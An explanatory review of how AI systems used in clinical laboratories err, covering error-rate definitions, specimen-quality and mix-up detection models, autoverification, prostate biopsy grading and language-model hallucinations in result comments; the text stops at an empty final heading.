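# AI errors in clinical laboratories: why they persist, and how staff and machines can share the work

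## What does AI do in a clinical laboratory, and how are its errors counted?

A clinical laboratory analyzes blood, urine and other specimens and reports the results to the clinicians who ordered them. Artificial intelligence (AI) here is mostly software trained on past data to do part of this work. It may judge whether a specimen is fit to test, recognize a pattern in an image, decide whether a result can be released, or draft a comment on what the result means. All such systems make errors, as do laboratories without AI. Comparing their error rates takes care because published figures count very different things.

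Laboratory professionals call the whole path of a test the total testing process. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes it as a step-by-step plan that starts with the right medical question and ends with the interpretation of the result. Its preanalytical phase is everything before the measurement, its analytical phase is the measurement itself, and its postanalytical phase is everything after.

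### One sample from order to report

A doctor might order three blood tests for a 70-year-old man with back pain and fatigue. Potassium and creatinine help to assess the kidneys, and protein electrophoresis separates the proteins in the blood and can reveal a cancer of the bone marrow. One tube of blood is enough for all three.

Software may help choose tests before anyone draws blood. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a trained model that helps clinicians use one specialized hormone-related test more sparingly, and language models that recommend tests for written case scenarios. A bad recommendation at this stage is hard to catch later because the laboratory will still run the wrong test correctly.

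A nurse then fills the tube and labels it. If the label carries another patient's name, the laboratory has a case of "wrong blood in tube". If the nurse draws the blood near a running drip, infusion fluid may dilute it. The tube looks normal in both cases. At reception, a robot can sort the tubes and pick out some visible faults. Once a centrifuge has separated the serum from the cells, a camera can photograph it. Red serum means that red cells have burst (hemolysis) and released their potassium, so the measured potassium will be too high. Yellow serum (icterus) and cloudy serum (lipemia) can interfere with other tests. Staff who still grade the serum by eye do not always agree, and a neural network trained on serum photographs can do the grading instead.

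At the measurement stage, staff check the analyzer by running control samples at set times, but a fault can start unnoticed between runs. Patient-based quality control uses patients' own results to detect such faults. If the average potassium of the last few hundred patients gradually rises, the cause is more likely to be the analyzer than the patients. The traditional version uses moving averages, which a change in the mix of patients can distort. In one newer version that Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe, a neural network predicts each patient's value from demographic data, and software monitors the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

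Electrophoresis produces an image, which AI classifies. The same review describes a system trained on more than 12,000 expert-annotated images. It labels the protein pattern and highlights the regions that contributed to its answer, so that a person can examine them too.

After measurement, the laboratory can check for sample mix-ups with a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one. A creatinine level that has tripled in a week may mean kidney failure, or it may mean the sample came from someone else. Conventional delta checks examine one substance at a time, whereas trained models use several substances and the relations between them. A mix-up is a preanalytical error even though the software finds it only after the measurement, so Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad sort AI applications by the source of error they address rather than by when the algorithm runs.

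The laboratory must now verify the results before releasing them. According to *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay tests*, a specialist who does this considers the patient's age, condition and diagnosis, sampling and receipt times, the analyzer's warnings, dangerously abnormal values and the delta checks, and relies heavily on experience. In autoverification, software releases a result without a person reviewing it first.

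The last step is interpretation, for which a language model can draft a comment. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* firmly separates this step from release. Release checks whether the number is valid and plausible, while interpretation requires knowing the patient's context, above all medication. Even if the man's potassium value is correct, the comment on it may be wrong because the person or model that wrote it did not know about his tablets.

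### Rules, trained models and language models

Quite different kinds of software can perform autoverification. The oldest kind follows fixed rules that people have written, such as "hold the potassium if the serum is hemolyzed". The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require that the software stop automatic release if a result fails any criterion, and that the laboratory check every rule before the system goes live. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it held a result, but it catches only the problems that the people who wrote it thought of.

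A trained model uses criteria that it learned from data and that nobody wrote, so in many cases nobody can say what they are. It takes in numbers or images and returns a category or a probability. The laboratory chooses the threshold above which a probability triggers a flag.

A large language model (LLM) produces text, and its answer can change with the wording of the request, technical settings and vendor updates. Its errors include fluent statements that the data do not support. Counting right and wrong answers therefore does not work well for such output.

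A fourth kind of AI chains these tools together, though so far it is more planned than used. *From automation to agentic artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Gruson, Gouget and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper from a division of the international federation for clinical chemistry, outlines an AI agent that handles a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The agent would look up earlier results and the state of the instruments, route the specimen, apply the rules for the test, validate the result, write the report with follow-up advice, and pass anything unusual to staff. The paper calls the studies behind such designs preliminary.

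Even the simpler kinds of AI are not yet common. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* (Othman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 128 people working in or with laboratory medicine, 15.6% of whom said their organization already used AI. Autoverification, by contrast, is an established tool in medium and large laboratories.

### From advice to unreviewed release

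How much a system may do alone is a separate matter from how it works. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US billing codes and which the association's panel revised in May 2026, sets out a scale for medical AI in general:

- Assistive software supplies relevant data without a score, a category or a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional does the interpreting.
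- Augmentative software computes a score or category that contributes to the patient's care, but draws no conclusion of its own.
- Autonomous software draws conclusions. At level I it recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a professional must accept or reject it. At level II a professional gets a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens. At level III the software starts the action itself, and it continues unless a professional steps in.

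On the electrophoresis image, highlighting a suspicious band would be roughly assistive, giving a risk score would be augmentative, and giving a finished diagnosis would be autonomous. This scale fits the rest of the laboratory less well, because releasing a potassium value is not a clinical conclusion. A simpler scale with three levels works better there. At the lowest level, the software advises a person who looks at every result. At the middle level, it holds back suspicious results and a person looks at the others. At the highest level, it releases results that no person has seen.

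Simple software can rank higher on this scale than more sophisticated software. Simple written rules can release results that no one has read, while language models in the studies to date mostly draft text or answer questions. Software in the middle of the scale can only hold results, so in principle it cannot send out a wrong one. But if staff start to treat unflagged results as already checked, the software is in effect releasing them.

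### How often laboratories err without AI

The largest recent count of laboratory errors comes from a core laboratory in St. Louis that issued 37.68 million billable results between January 2022 and May 2023. Lin (2025), in *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors in clinical laboratory testing*, reports 87,317 errors, or 0.23% of results, identified from interventions by technologists, incident reports from hospital staff and automated searches of the laboratory's information system. Of these errors, 98.4% were preanalytical, 0.5% analytical and 1.1% postanalytical.

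Two older studies from the urgent-test ("stat") laboratory of the university hospital in Padua found errors in another way. *Mistakes in a stat laboratory* (Plebani and Carraro, 1997) reports three months of monitoring in four hospital departments, and *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Plebani, 2007) describes a repeat ten years later. In the repeat, physicians and nurses checked every result they received, and a laboratory physician visited daily to assess any they doubted. Among 51,746 analyses, they questioned 393 findings, of which 160 proved to be laboratory errors. The error rate was 0.31%, down from 0.47% in the first study. Of the errors in the repeat, 61.9% were preanalytical, 15% analytical and 23.1% postanalytical.

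The two overall rates are close partly by chance, because they measure different things. Hemolysis makes up 69.6% of the St. Louis errors, and a laboratory often notices it before reporting anything. Without hemolysis, 26,569 errors remain, which is 0.07% of results by the study's own counts (the abstract prints 0.06%). The Padua errors had already got past the laboratory and reached a ward, so 0.31% is the better estimate of how often that happens, though it comes from a small study that is now twenty years old. The best available figure for how often anything goes wrong is 0.23%. Both rates leave out errors that nobody noticed.

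The published shares by phase differ even more. Othman and colleagues give 46 to 68.2% of errors before the analysis and 18.5 to 47% after it, against the 98.4% before it in St. Louis. A good part of this difference comes from how people look for errors. Automated searches pick up every hemolyzed specimen, whereas a physician on a ward never sees the specimens the laboratory rejected but does notice late or missing reports. Voluntary reports include only what somebody thought worth reporting. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory Testing Process* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) puts 77.1% of 327 such errors before the analysis, 13.5% during it and 8.0% after it. Because the shares also depend on one another, removing the hemolyzed specimens from the St. Louis count raises the analytical share from 0.5 to 1.7% with no change in the analyzers.

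Error counts also depend on how a study defines an error. Plebani and Carraro counted any defect between the ordering of a test and the report. *Streamlining Molecular and Serology Laboratory Operations*, a study of one laboratory over six months of 2023, found errors in 2,449 of 12,236 samples (one in five). The preanalytical errors it lists include request forms that lack a diagnosis or the treating physician's details. These are defects, but most of them will not make a test result wrong. Many preanalytical errors also arise outside the laboratory's control. *Errors in clinical laboratories or errors in laboratory medicine?* (Plebani, 2006) traces such problems to physicians, nurses, blood collectors and badly designed processes.

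The error rate also depends on what is counted. The same 87,317 errors in St. Louis amount to 0.23% of results but about 0.79% of specimens, because one specimen yields several results. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory counted events. *Finding and fixing large-scale laboratory errors* (Ford, 2013) reports 2,053 events in a year with more than 5.5 million results. Only 693 required revised results, and 15 affected more than 20 patients each. Dividing events by results would give a misleadingly low rate, since a single analytical fault can spoil hundreds of results before anyone finds it. In one case at Mayo, a common over-the-counter medicine caused falsely high chloride readings on one type of analyzer. Repeating the test gave the same wrong value, and the laboratory found the cause only after a resident physician asked about it.

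### Counting the errors of an AI system

The measures are easier to define with an example. Suppose a laboratory produces 10,000 results a day, of which 100 are faulty. An AI system screens them all, flags the suspicious ones for staff and releases the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 faulty results and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and held | 80 | 198 | 278 |
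| Released at once | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty results that the system flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of sound results that it does not flag, here 98%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 278, or 29%, so staff who check the flags will find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten.

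Each of the 198 sound results in the queue is a false hold, which takes up time and delays a valid result. Each of the 20 faulty results that were released is a false release, which may lead a clinician to treat a patient based on a wrong number. Because the harms differ so much, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want studies to report the two errors separately. Readers also need to know what a "false-release rate" is a percentage of, because the same 20 results are 20% of the faulty results and 0.21% of the released ones.

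The residual error rate is the share of released results that are still wrong after all machine and human checks. For the 9,722 results released automatically, the rate is the same 0.21%. For the whole day's results, it depends on the staff. If they catch all 80 faulty results in the queue and release the 198 sound ones, 20 of the 9,920 released results are wrong, or 0.20%. If they also release 20 of the faulty results, 40 of 9,940 are wrong, and the rate doubles to 0.40% even though the AI performed the same.

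Accuracy can mislead when few results are faulty. A vendor could truthfully call this system 98% accurate, since it sorts 9,782 of the 10,000 results correctly. Software that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, yet it would release all 100 faulty results. Accuracy can also rank the better of two systems lower. Suppose the laboratory lowers the threshold so that the AI flags 95 of the faulty results and 10% of the sound ones. Accuracy drops to 90%, but the laboratory releases only 5 faulty results instead of 20. False holds rise from 198 to 990 a day. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the test and on how many staff can review the held results.

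The example assumes that 1% of results are faulty, which makes the AI's flags look more reliable than they would at a lower rate. At the St. Louis rate of 0.23%, there would be 23 faulty results a day. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would flag about 18 of them along with 200 sound ones, so only one flag in twelve would be right. Wrong blood in tube is rarer than faults in general. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that one set of models for detecting it had positive predictive values from 1% to 67%, depending on the threshold, when the errors were simulated at a realistically low frequency.

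The table also depends on knowing which 100 results are faulty. In a real study, investigators identify the faulty results using a reference standard, which is the method or expert verdict they take as the truth, so every figure above is only as accurate as that standard.

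## How often does AI err in routine laboratory tasks?

Published error rates for trained models range from 0.02% of tube checks to 48% of cancer grades. The tasks vary in difficulty, and the testing methods vary at least as much. Some investigators created faults for the test, while others looked for them in old records. Error rates can also be calculated as a share of all specimens or of only the faulty ones. Language models need different tests because their answers are harder to score.

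### Faulty tubes, discolored serum and diluted blood

The lowest error rate comes from a robot that sorts blood tubes at reception. In *Measuring the performance of an artificial intelligence-based robot that classifies blood tubes*, Şişman, Başok and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,000 tubes in seven scenarios and repeated each run five times, for 5,000 checks in total. Two experts from the same laboratory had recorded where each tube belonged and any faults it had. The robot was right in 99.98% of the checks, or all but one, and it caught every faulty tube.

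However, the 5,000 checks covered only 1,000 tubes, each checked five times. A robot that reads a label correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats mostly show that it is consistent. One mistake in 5,000 separate tubes would put the true error rate below about 0.1% (with 95% confidence), whereas one in 1,000 only puts it below about 0.5%. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also warn against expecting the same performance in routine use, because the investigators had defined the faults in advance. The result also does not apply to faults that are not visible from the outside, such as another patient's blood in a correctly labelled tube.

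Software that grades serum by its color makes more mistakes. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a model that Chen and colleagues developed on 21,000 serum samples and tested on another 21,000. It correctly identified whether hemolysis was present in 97% of the test samples, whether icterus was present in 93%, and whether lipemia was present in 97%. It was therefore wrong about roughly 630 samples for hemolysis, 1,470 for icterus and 630 for lipemia. The accuracy figures do not show how many of these errors were missed faults and how many were false alarms.

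The reference standard is also a problem if it is somebody's visual impression of the serum. *A deep learning-based system for assessment of serum quality using sample images* avoids this by using 16,427 images of samples whose hemolysis, icterus and lipemia indices were already known. The model recognized unfit samples with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.983. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty sample a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How often the model misses faulty samples or flags sound ones depends on the threshold the laboratory picks. An analyzer can also measure the same indices. According to the review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC), Analytical and Preanalytical Error Detection in Clinical Laboratory*, the advantage of photographs is that they are faster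 and only slightly less accurate.

An accuracy figure can reveal little about how well software detects an uncommon problem, such as clotted samples. Fang and colleagues trained a neural network to find clots in samples for coagulation tests, and it classified 97% of samples correctly (cited in Kuan, Kok and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in clinical thrombosis and hemostasis*). But only 192 of the 3,081 samples were clotted, so software that never flagged anything would have scored 94%. If the 97% applies to the whole set, the network made about 92 mistakes. These could range from all false alarms to all missed clots, in which case the network missed almost half of the clotted samples.

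Dilution by infusion fluid is harder to detect because the sample looks normal. It affects about 2% of complete blood counts, according to HCPLive's *Can AI Fix This Hidden Hospital Error?* (2026). Typically, the hemoglobin value drops without explanation and then recovers without treatment, but by then the patient may have received an unnecessary transfusion. At a meeting of the blood-banking association AABB (2025), Carly Maucione of Washington University in St. Louis described models for finding such samples in past data. Her team used 1,000 sets of counts from each of two sites. Each set included the count in question, the one before it and the one after, which a laboratory would not yet have when it has to release a count the same day.

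HCPLive reports AUCs of 0.972 and 0.957 for the models and says Maucione does not consider them ready for routine use. One likely difficulty is false flags. By a rough calculation that assumes the scores follow bell-shaped curves, a model with an AUC of 0.97 that catches 90% of diluted samples will also flag about 8% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 blood counts, 20 would be diluted. The model would flag 18 of those and 78 sound ones, so about four in five flags would be false.

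Past records are also an unreliable reference standard because laboratories miss some diluted samples. Spies and colleagues, whose work Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also cover, had a model look for unusual patterns in a very large set of metabolic panels without telling it which samples were contaminated. It found contaminated samples that the laboratory had not noticed. A study that treated the laboratory's records as correct would have counted them as false alarms.

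### Mix-ups, and why most alerts can be false

Wrong blood in tube is the most studied of these faults and also one of the rarest. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) put the rate at about 1 in 1,000 samples, which they think is probably too low because many cases go unreported. Because confirmed cases are scarce, investigators usually simulate them by pairing one patient's earlier results with another patient's current ones. They then test whether the model can tell these false pairs from real ones.

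Trained models do better than the usual delta checks on such data. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe two studies by Seok and colleagues on tumor markers, substances in the blood that can indicate cancer. In the first, with 246,261 records, neural networks separated simulated mix-ups from genuine pairs more consistently than three conventional formulas for the change between two results. The second is the better test because the investigators developed their models on 397,751 results and then tried them on 215,339 results from three independent laboratories. The models still outperformed the conventional methods, but their performance varied by marker and laboratory.

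Whether a laboratory can use such a model depends mostly on its false alerts. If p is the share of samples that are mix-ups, then

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

When p is 0.001, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first unless the specificity is extremely close to 100%. The table applies the formula to 100,000 samples with 100 mix-ups, of which the model catches 80.

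| Specificity | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 999 | 7.4% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 44% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 89% |

The model catches the same 80 mix-ups in every row of the table, but the share of alerts that are correct rises from one in 60 in the first row to nearly nine in ten in the last. Even a model with high accuracy can produce mostly false alerts. Kuan and colleagues cite a model by Zhou and colleagues that used 22 items of the blood count and was 93.1% accurate, much more accurate than conventional delta checks. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 93.1%, only about one alert in 75 would be correct at a mix-up rate of 1 in 1,000.

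The range of 1% to 67% given earlier for the positive predictive value comes from Graham and colleagues, who made mix-ups realistically rare in test data mostly from children. It applies to blood counts that include a breakdown of white cells by type, and without the breakdown the range was 1% to 75%. At the highest threshold, a laboratory could get two or three correct alerts for each false one, but it would also miss more mix-ups, so the threshold with the highest positive predictive value is not necessarily the best.

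The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how much work and delay each one causes. At 99% specificity, the model in the table flags about 1% of samples. A mix-up can lead to the wrong treatment for two patients, so 13 needless checks for each one found may be worthwhile if staff can settle most alerts by phoning the ward or asking for a new sample, but perhaps not if every alert delays an urgent result. Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood in ..."*, considered the earlier models unsuitable for routine use, partly because they had low positive predictive value and could not handle missing values. They designed their own model, trained and first evaluated on 135,128 pairs of current and previous blood counts, to solve both problems.

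*Machine learning models outperform manual result review*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that the models had higher sensitivity and specificity than laboratory staff reviewing results by hand. This comparison does not show how well staff do when they supervise such a model.

Simulated mix-ups could bias the figures in either direction. Pairing patients at random may make the task too easy, because real mix-ups often involve two patients on the same ward, who may have similar diseases and blood counts. But the "genuine" pairs include real mix-ups that nobody noticed. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 800 of the 799,721 samples used by Sürmeli and colleagues would have come from the wrong patient, and any the laboratory missed would count as false alarms when the model flagged them.

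### Faults in the analyzer

When an analyzer starts to read too high, every result is wrong until somebody notices. Studies of patient-based quality control therefore measure how long a method takes to detect an error, rather than the share of specimens it misjudges. Investigators take past results, add an artificial error partway through, and count how many patients' results are affected before the method raises an alarm. They have to hold the false alarm rate constant, because any method can detect errors sooner if it is allowed more false alarms.

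*A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three quality control methods for tumor markers. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the study covered six markers and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. They report that a neural network reduced the number of results affected before detection by an average of 62% compared with the traditional method. At that average, if the traditional method let 100 wrong results through, the neural network would let through 38. The 62% is a relative improvement, not an error rate, so a laboratory also needs the absolute numbers to know how many patients a fault would still affect.

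The gain may be smaller elsewhere. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, a review of a blood-clotting test, cautions that the improvement depends heavily on the structure of the data, the local mix of patients and the calibration, and that no laboratory should expect a fixed gain. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that AI needed fewer patient results than the traditional method only for selected substances and settings.

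The study by Liang and colleagues has the most convincing design of the quality-control studies that Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad discuss. They built models for ten substances using data from eight hospitals and tested them in three others. In those three hospitals, the models detected simulated errors better than conventional methods did, especially small errors and errors in certain substances. However, a model can flag an analyzer fault when only the patients have changed, because the season, the referral pattern and the balance of inpatients and outpatients all shift the average result.

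### Finding abnormal proteins and releasing results

On the electrophoresis test, the model looks for an M-protein, an antibody that a single line of cells overproduces and that can be a sign of bone-marrow cancer. Elfert and colleagues compared five methods on data from 69,722 people and tested them on 1,000 separate samples. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the best method was 99.1% accurate, with a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 99.8%, and compared favorably with the laboratory experts who took part.

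These percentages fit a test set in which the model missed 7 of 69 M-proteins and wrongly flagged 2 of the 931 samples without one. It missed about one M-protein in ten, although it was wrong on fewer than one sample in a hundred overall. Because only 69 samples were positive, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 95%. A later Finnish study of 34,625 patients by Lahtiharju and colleagues supports automating part of this work, although it too relied on past samples.

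Zhu and colleagues ran a test closer to daily work, in which AI verified laboratory results. They trained three models on 6,382 reports with 38 biochemical variables. They split the reports into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.985, against 0.742 for logistic regression, a simpler method. In a double-blind test in operation, the system passed 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and the median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes.

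The 0.62% false-negative rate is harder to interpret than the time saved, because Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad give no denominator. Out of 10,000 reports, the system would pass 8,814 and leave 1,186 to staff. The 0.62% would mean 62 false releases if it refers to all reports, 55 if it refers to the passed ones, and about one if it refers to the faulty ones and there were 200 of those. If the study counted a pass as the positive outcome, a false negative would instead be a report held needlessly. None of these rates is comparable with the 0.23% in St. Louis, which is a share of results rather than reports, and one report contains many results.

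The reference standard for releasing a result is usually weaker than the one for a serum index. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an older study by Demirci and colleagues in which seven laboratory specialists set by consensus the rules for verifying 13 substances. A network scored against such rules can at best agree with the specialists, so releasing a wrong result counts as correct if all seven would have released it.

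### Cancer in prostate biopsies

AI models that read tissue slides have performed well on average. Othman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies of AI in digital pathology, which found a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and a mean specificity of 93.3%. The models therefore missed, on average, about 4% of diseased cases and wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy ones. The studies differed so much in design that these averages are a poor guide to how well any one product performs or which lesions it misses.

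*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle Biopsies* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that marks suspected cancer on slides of prostate tissue and suggests a grade from 1 to 5. The grade reflects how aggressive the cancer looks and strongly influences treatment. Two specialists in urological pathology settled the correct diagnosis for each of the 150 test slides. Eleven other pathologists read the same slides without AI, and the investigators used their majority verdict as the comparison.

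| | AI | Majority of 11 pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 0 of 109 | 2 of 109 |
| Benign slides called cancer | 3 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

The difference between the two columns is too small to show which is better. Zero misses in 109 cancers is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, the test included few of the cancers that are easiest to miss. Both cancers the pathologists overlooked were small and low-grade, but only 4 of the 109 had the lowest grade, while 38 had the highest.

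In all three false alarms, the model mistook a slide defect for cancer. Two were folded tissue and one was a staining defect. The paper compares the resulting false-positive rate of 7.3% with a target of at most 5% "of the total cases" and concludes that the model narrowly missed it. But the 7.3% is 3 of the 41 benign slides. The target refers to total cases, and 3 of all 150 slides is 2%, which would meet it.

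Grading was much less reliable than detection. The model's grade matched the specialists' in only 57 of 109 cancers. It was too high in 47 and too low in 5. In 14 cancers it was off by two grades or more, and in two of those the model misclassified slide defects as the most aggressive kind of tumor and graded a grade 2 cancer as grade 5. Dense inflammation could cause similar errors. The model misgraded all four grade 1 cancers. Grading a cancer too high can push a patient toward heavier treatment than he needs.

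Some disagreement about grades is normal, because pathologists disagree too. Saraf and colleagues mention an earlier review of 96 biopsies in which the grades fully agreed in only 72% of cases. This may explain some of the differences of one grade, but not why nine out of ten of the model's errors went in the same direction. That pattern suggests a systematic fault that the model's developers could correct.

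### Weaknesses of the evidence

| Task | Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tubes (Şişman and colleagues) | 1,000 tubes, five runs | 1 error in 5,000 checks | Staged faults |
| Grading serum (Chen) | 21,000 samples | 3 to 7% of samples wrong | Accuracy mixes the two kinds of error |
| Finding clots (Fang) | 3,081 samples, 192 clotted | 3% of samples wrong | Accuracy mixes the two kinds of error |
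| Finding diluted blood (Maucione) | 1,000 sets of counts at each of two sites | AUC 0.972 and 0.957 | Past data, no threshold |
| Finding mix-ups (Graham) | Rare simulated mix-ups | 25 to 99% of alerts false | Simulated errors |
| Detecting analyzer faults (Su and colleagues) | Six tumor markers | 62% fewer results affected | Gain depends on local patients |
| Finding M-proteins (Elfert) | 1,000 samples | 10.1% missed, 0.2% falsely flagged | Only about 69 positive samples |
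| Releasing results (Zhu) | Test in operation | 0.62% "false negatives" | Denominator unclear |
| Finding prostate cancer (Saraf and colleagues) | 150 slides | 0% missed, 7.3% falsely flagged | Few low-grade cancers |
| Grading prostate cancer (Saraf and colleagues) | 109 cancers | 48% of grades differ | Experts themselves disagree |

Most of these studies are retrospective, meaning that the investigators ran the model on stored data with known outcomes. This is cheap and harmless to patients, but it leaves out late samples, unusual requests and the way staff react to alerts. Othman and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that 126 had also undergone only retrospective evaluation when the manufacturers applied. For 93 of the devices, no evaluation at more than one site had been publicly reported. Silent running,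 in which a model processes live samples without affecting any result, would capture some of what retrospective studies miss, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend it as the step before clinical use.

Many models have also been used in only one laboratory. Laboratories use different analyzers, reagents, calibrations and units, and a model can learn the peculiarities of a single laboratory. Saraf and colleagues drew slides from several Indian institutions, which is a strength, but scanned them all with the same type of scanner. Four of the authors also worked for the company that developed the software. An independent group should therefore repeat the test, although the company ties do not make the counts wrong.

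A model can also score well for the wrong reason. LabMedica's *Machine Learning Model Shows Promise for Improving Metanephrine Testing Accuracy* describes a model for a hormone test. While trying out a prototype, its developers found that part of its apparent success came from which other tests clinicians had ordered. A doctor who suspects a disease orders more tests for it, so the model had partly learned to detect the doctor's suspicion. Such a model looks accurate on past data but adds little to what the doctor already thinks.

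Most studies also don't check what happens when the measurements that go into the model are slightly off. Yesil and colleagues did this for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They added 26 realistic combinations of measurement error to the laboratory values. The model's performance shifted, but the differences in AUC were not statistically significant. This is reassuring for that model, but the result can't be assumed to hold for others.

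Publication bias probably makes AI look more accurate than it is. Investigators are more likely to submit successes than failures, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suspect that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial and locally built systems often stay unpublished, though nobody knows how many there are. A laboratory considering one of these models should therefore expect a higher error rate than the published figures until it has tested the model on its own samples.

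## How do language models err when they interpret laboratory results?

A single comment from a language model may contain twenty statements, one of which is false. Tests of these models therefore need people to judge the text, and the results depend on how strict those people are.

### How a language model writes a comment

Suppose the 70-year-old man's potassium is 5.2 mmol/L and the laboratory asks a language model to comment on it. The model receives the results and the instructions as one piece of text, the prompt. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It takes one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the comment is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of text.

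This process can produce a false reference limit even when nothing has malfunctioned. Once the model has written "above the upper limit of", it has to supply a number, and for potassium 5.0 is likely because many texts give that limit. If this laboratory's own limit is 5.3, the comment will be wrong to describe a result between the two as high. The sentence still reads well because the training text contained countless similar sentences, though it probably contained nothing about this laboratory.

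Language models produce unsupported causes in the same way. After "probably due to", the likely continuations are common causes of high potassium, such as kidney disease, and the model may name one even if nothing in the report points to it. The next sentences build on the mistake because it is now part of the text the model is continuing. Asking for an explanation doesn't help much, since the model generates the explanation in the same way. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn against assuming that such explanations describe the computation that produced the answer.

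The same prompt can also produce different comments, because models are usually set to sometimes pick a less likely token. A setting called temperature controls how often they do this. A low temperature makes the answers more consistent but not more correct. If the wrong limit, 5.0, is the most likely number, a low temperature makes the model give it more often.

### Invented facts and unsupported conclusions

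A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, counted hallucinations in the models' comments on 100 real blood-count reports from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. They ran the three models in August 2025. Each prompt included the reference intervals, the analyzer's warnings, the patient's complaint, the examination findings and the diagnosis the clinician suspected. Four laboratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. They counted only fabricated facts as hallucinations and classed conclusions that went beyond the evidence as reasoning errors.

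GPT-5 produced 12 hallucinations, all when explaining the analyzer's warnings. For example, it recommended correcting the white cell count by hand, although modern analyzers correct it automatically. It also misidentified percentages from a manual cell count as instrument readings. Staff who followed such advice would do unnecessary work and delay the report. Grok 4 produced no hallucinations, and DeepSeek R1 produced one, a misread reference limit.

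All three models made reasoning errors. They inferred the state of a disease from a single result, and sometimes used terms that no guideline supported to say that it was progressing. A study by Bhasuran and colleagues, which Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad summarize, suggests the same weakness. Across 99 scenarios about three common blood tests, the models it tested did worse as the questions about cause and effect got harder. They had most trouble with counterfactual questions, such as what a result would have been if the patient had not taken a drug.

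Average scores can hide such errors. GPT-5 produced 12 hallucinations but still had the highest median safety score, 4.25 out of 5, although its lead over DeepSeek R1 was not statistically significant.

### Omissions, units and instruments

Omissions are harder to count than false statements because nothing in the text looks wrong. To find them, a reviewer needs a list of what the comment should have mentioned, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such list for each case.

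The chatbot in the study with the best published result may have left out an abnormal value. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Clinical Chemistry*, D'Urso, Paladini and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot explain 100 reports from three Italian laboratories to patients. Three experienced laboratory physicians found no errors. In one of the printed examples, however, the chatbot mentions a slightly raised protein fraction in an eight-year-old girl and calls all her other results normal, although the paper's table lists her cholesterol as 196 mg/dL, above the upper limit of 170.

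A model can also fail to notice that a sample is unfit for testing, and its comment may then fit the results but be wrong about the patient. Spies and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on simulated results from blood contaminated with infusion fluid. Trained healthcare professionals recognized the contamination better than the model did.

Units are another source of error because laboratories report the same substance in different units. A creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL is about 115 µmol/L, and a model that applies the limits for one unit to a value in the other will badly misinterpret the result. The Italian chatbot handled both units correctly. A model can still make a wrong comparison when the units are correct, as DeepSeek R1 did when it misread the correct reference limit in its prompt.

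Models also tend to miss information that is specific to an instrument or method. Liu and colleagues gave five models 120 real urinalysis reports from patients with kidney disease. Several did well overall, but models still hallucinated and struggled with details specific to the analyzer. Yu and colleagues asked three models to match 75 laboratory tests to codes in LOINC, an international system for naming tests. Many answers were only partly right because the code did not fit the measurement method. General medical knowledge helps little here, because two analyzers that measure the same substance can need different limits and warnings.

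### How the prompt changes the answer

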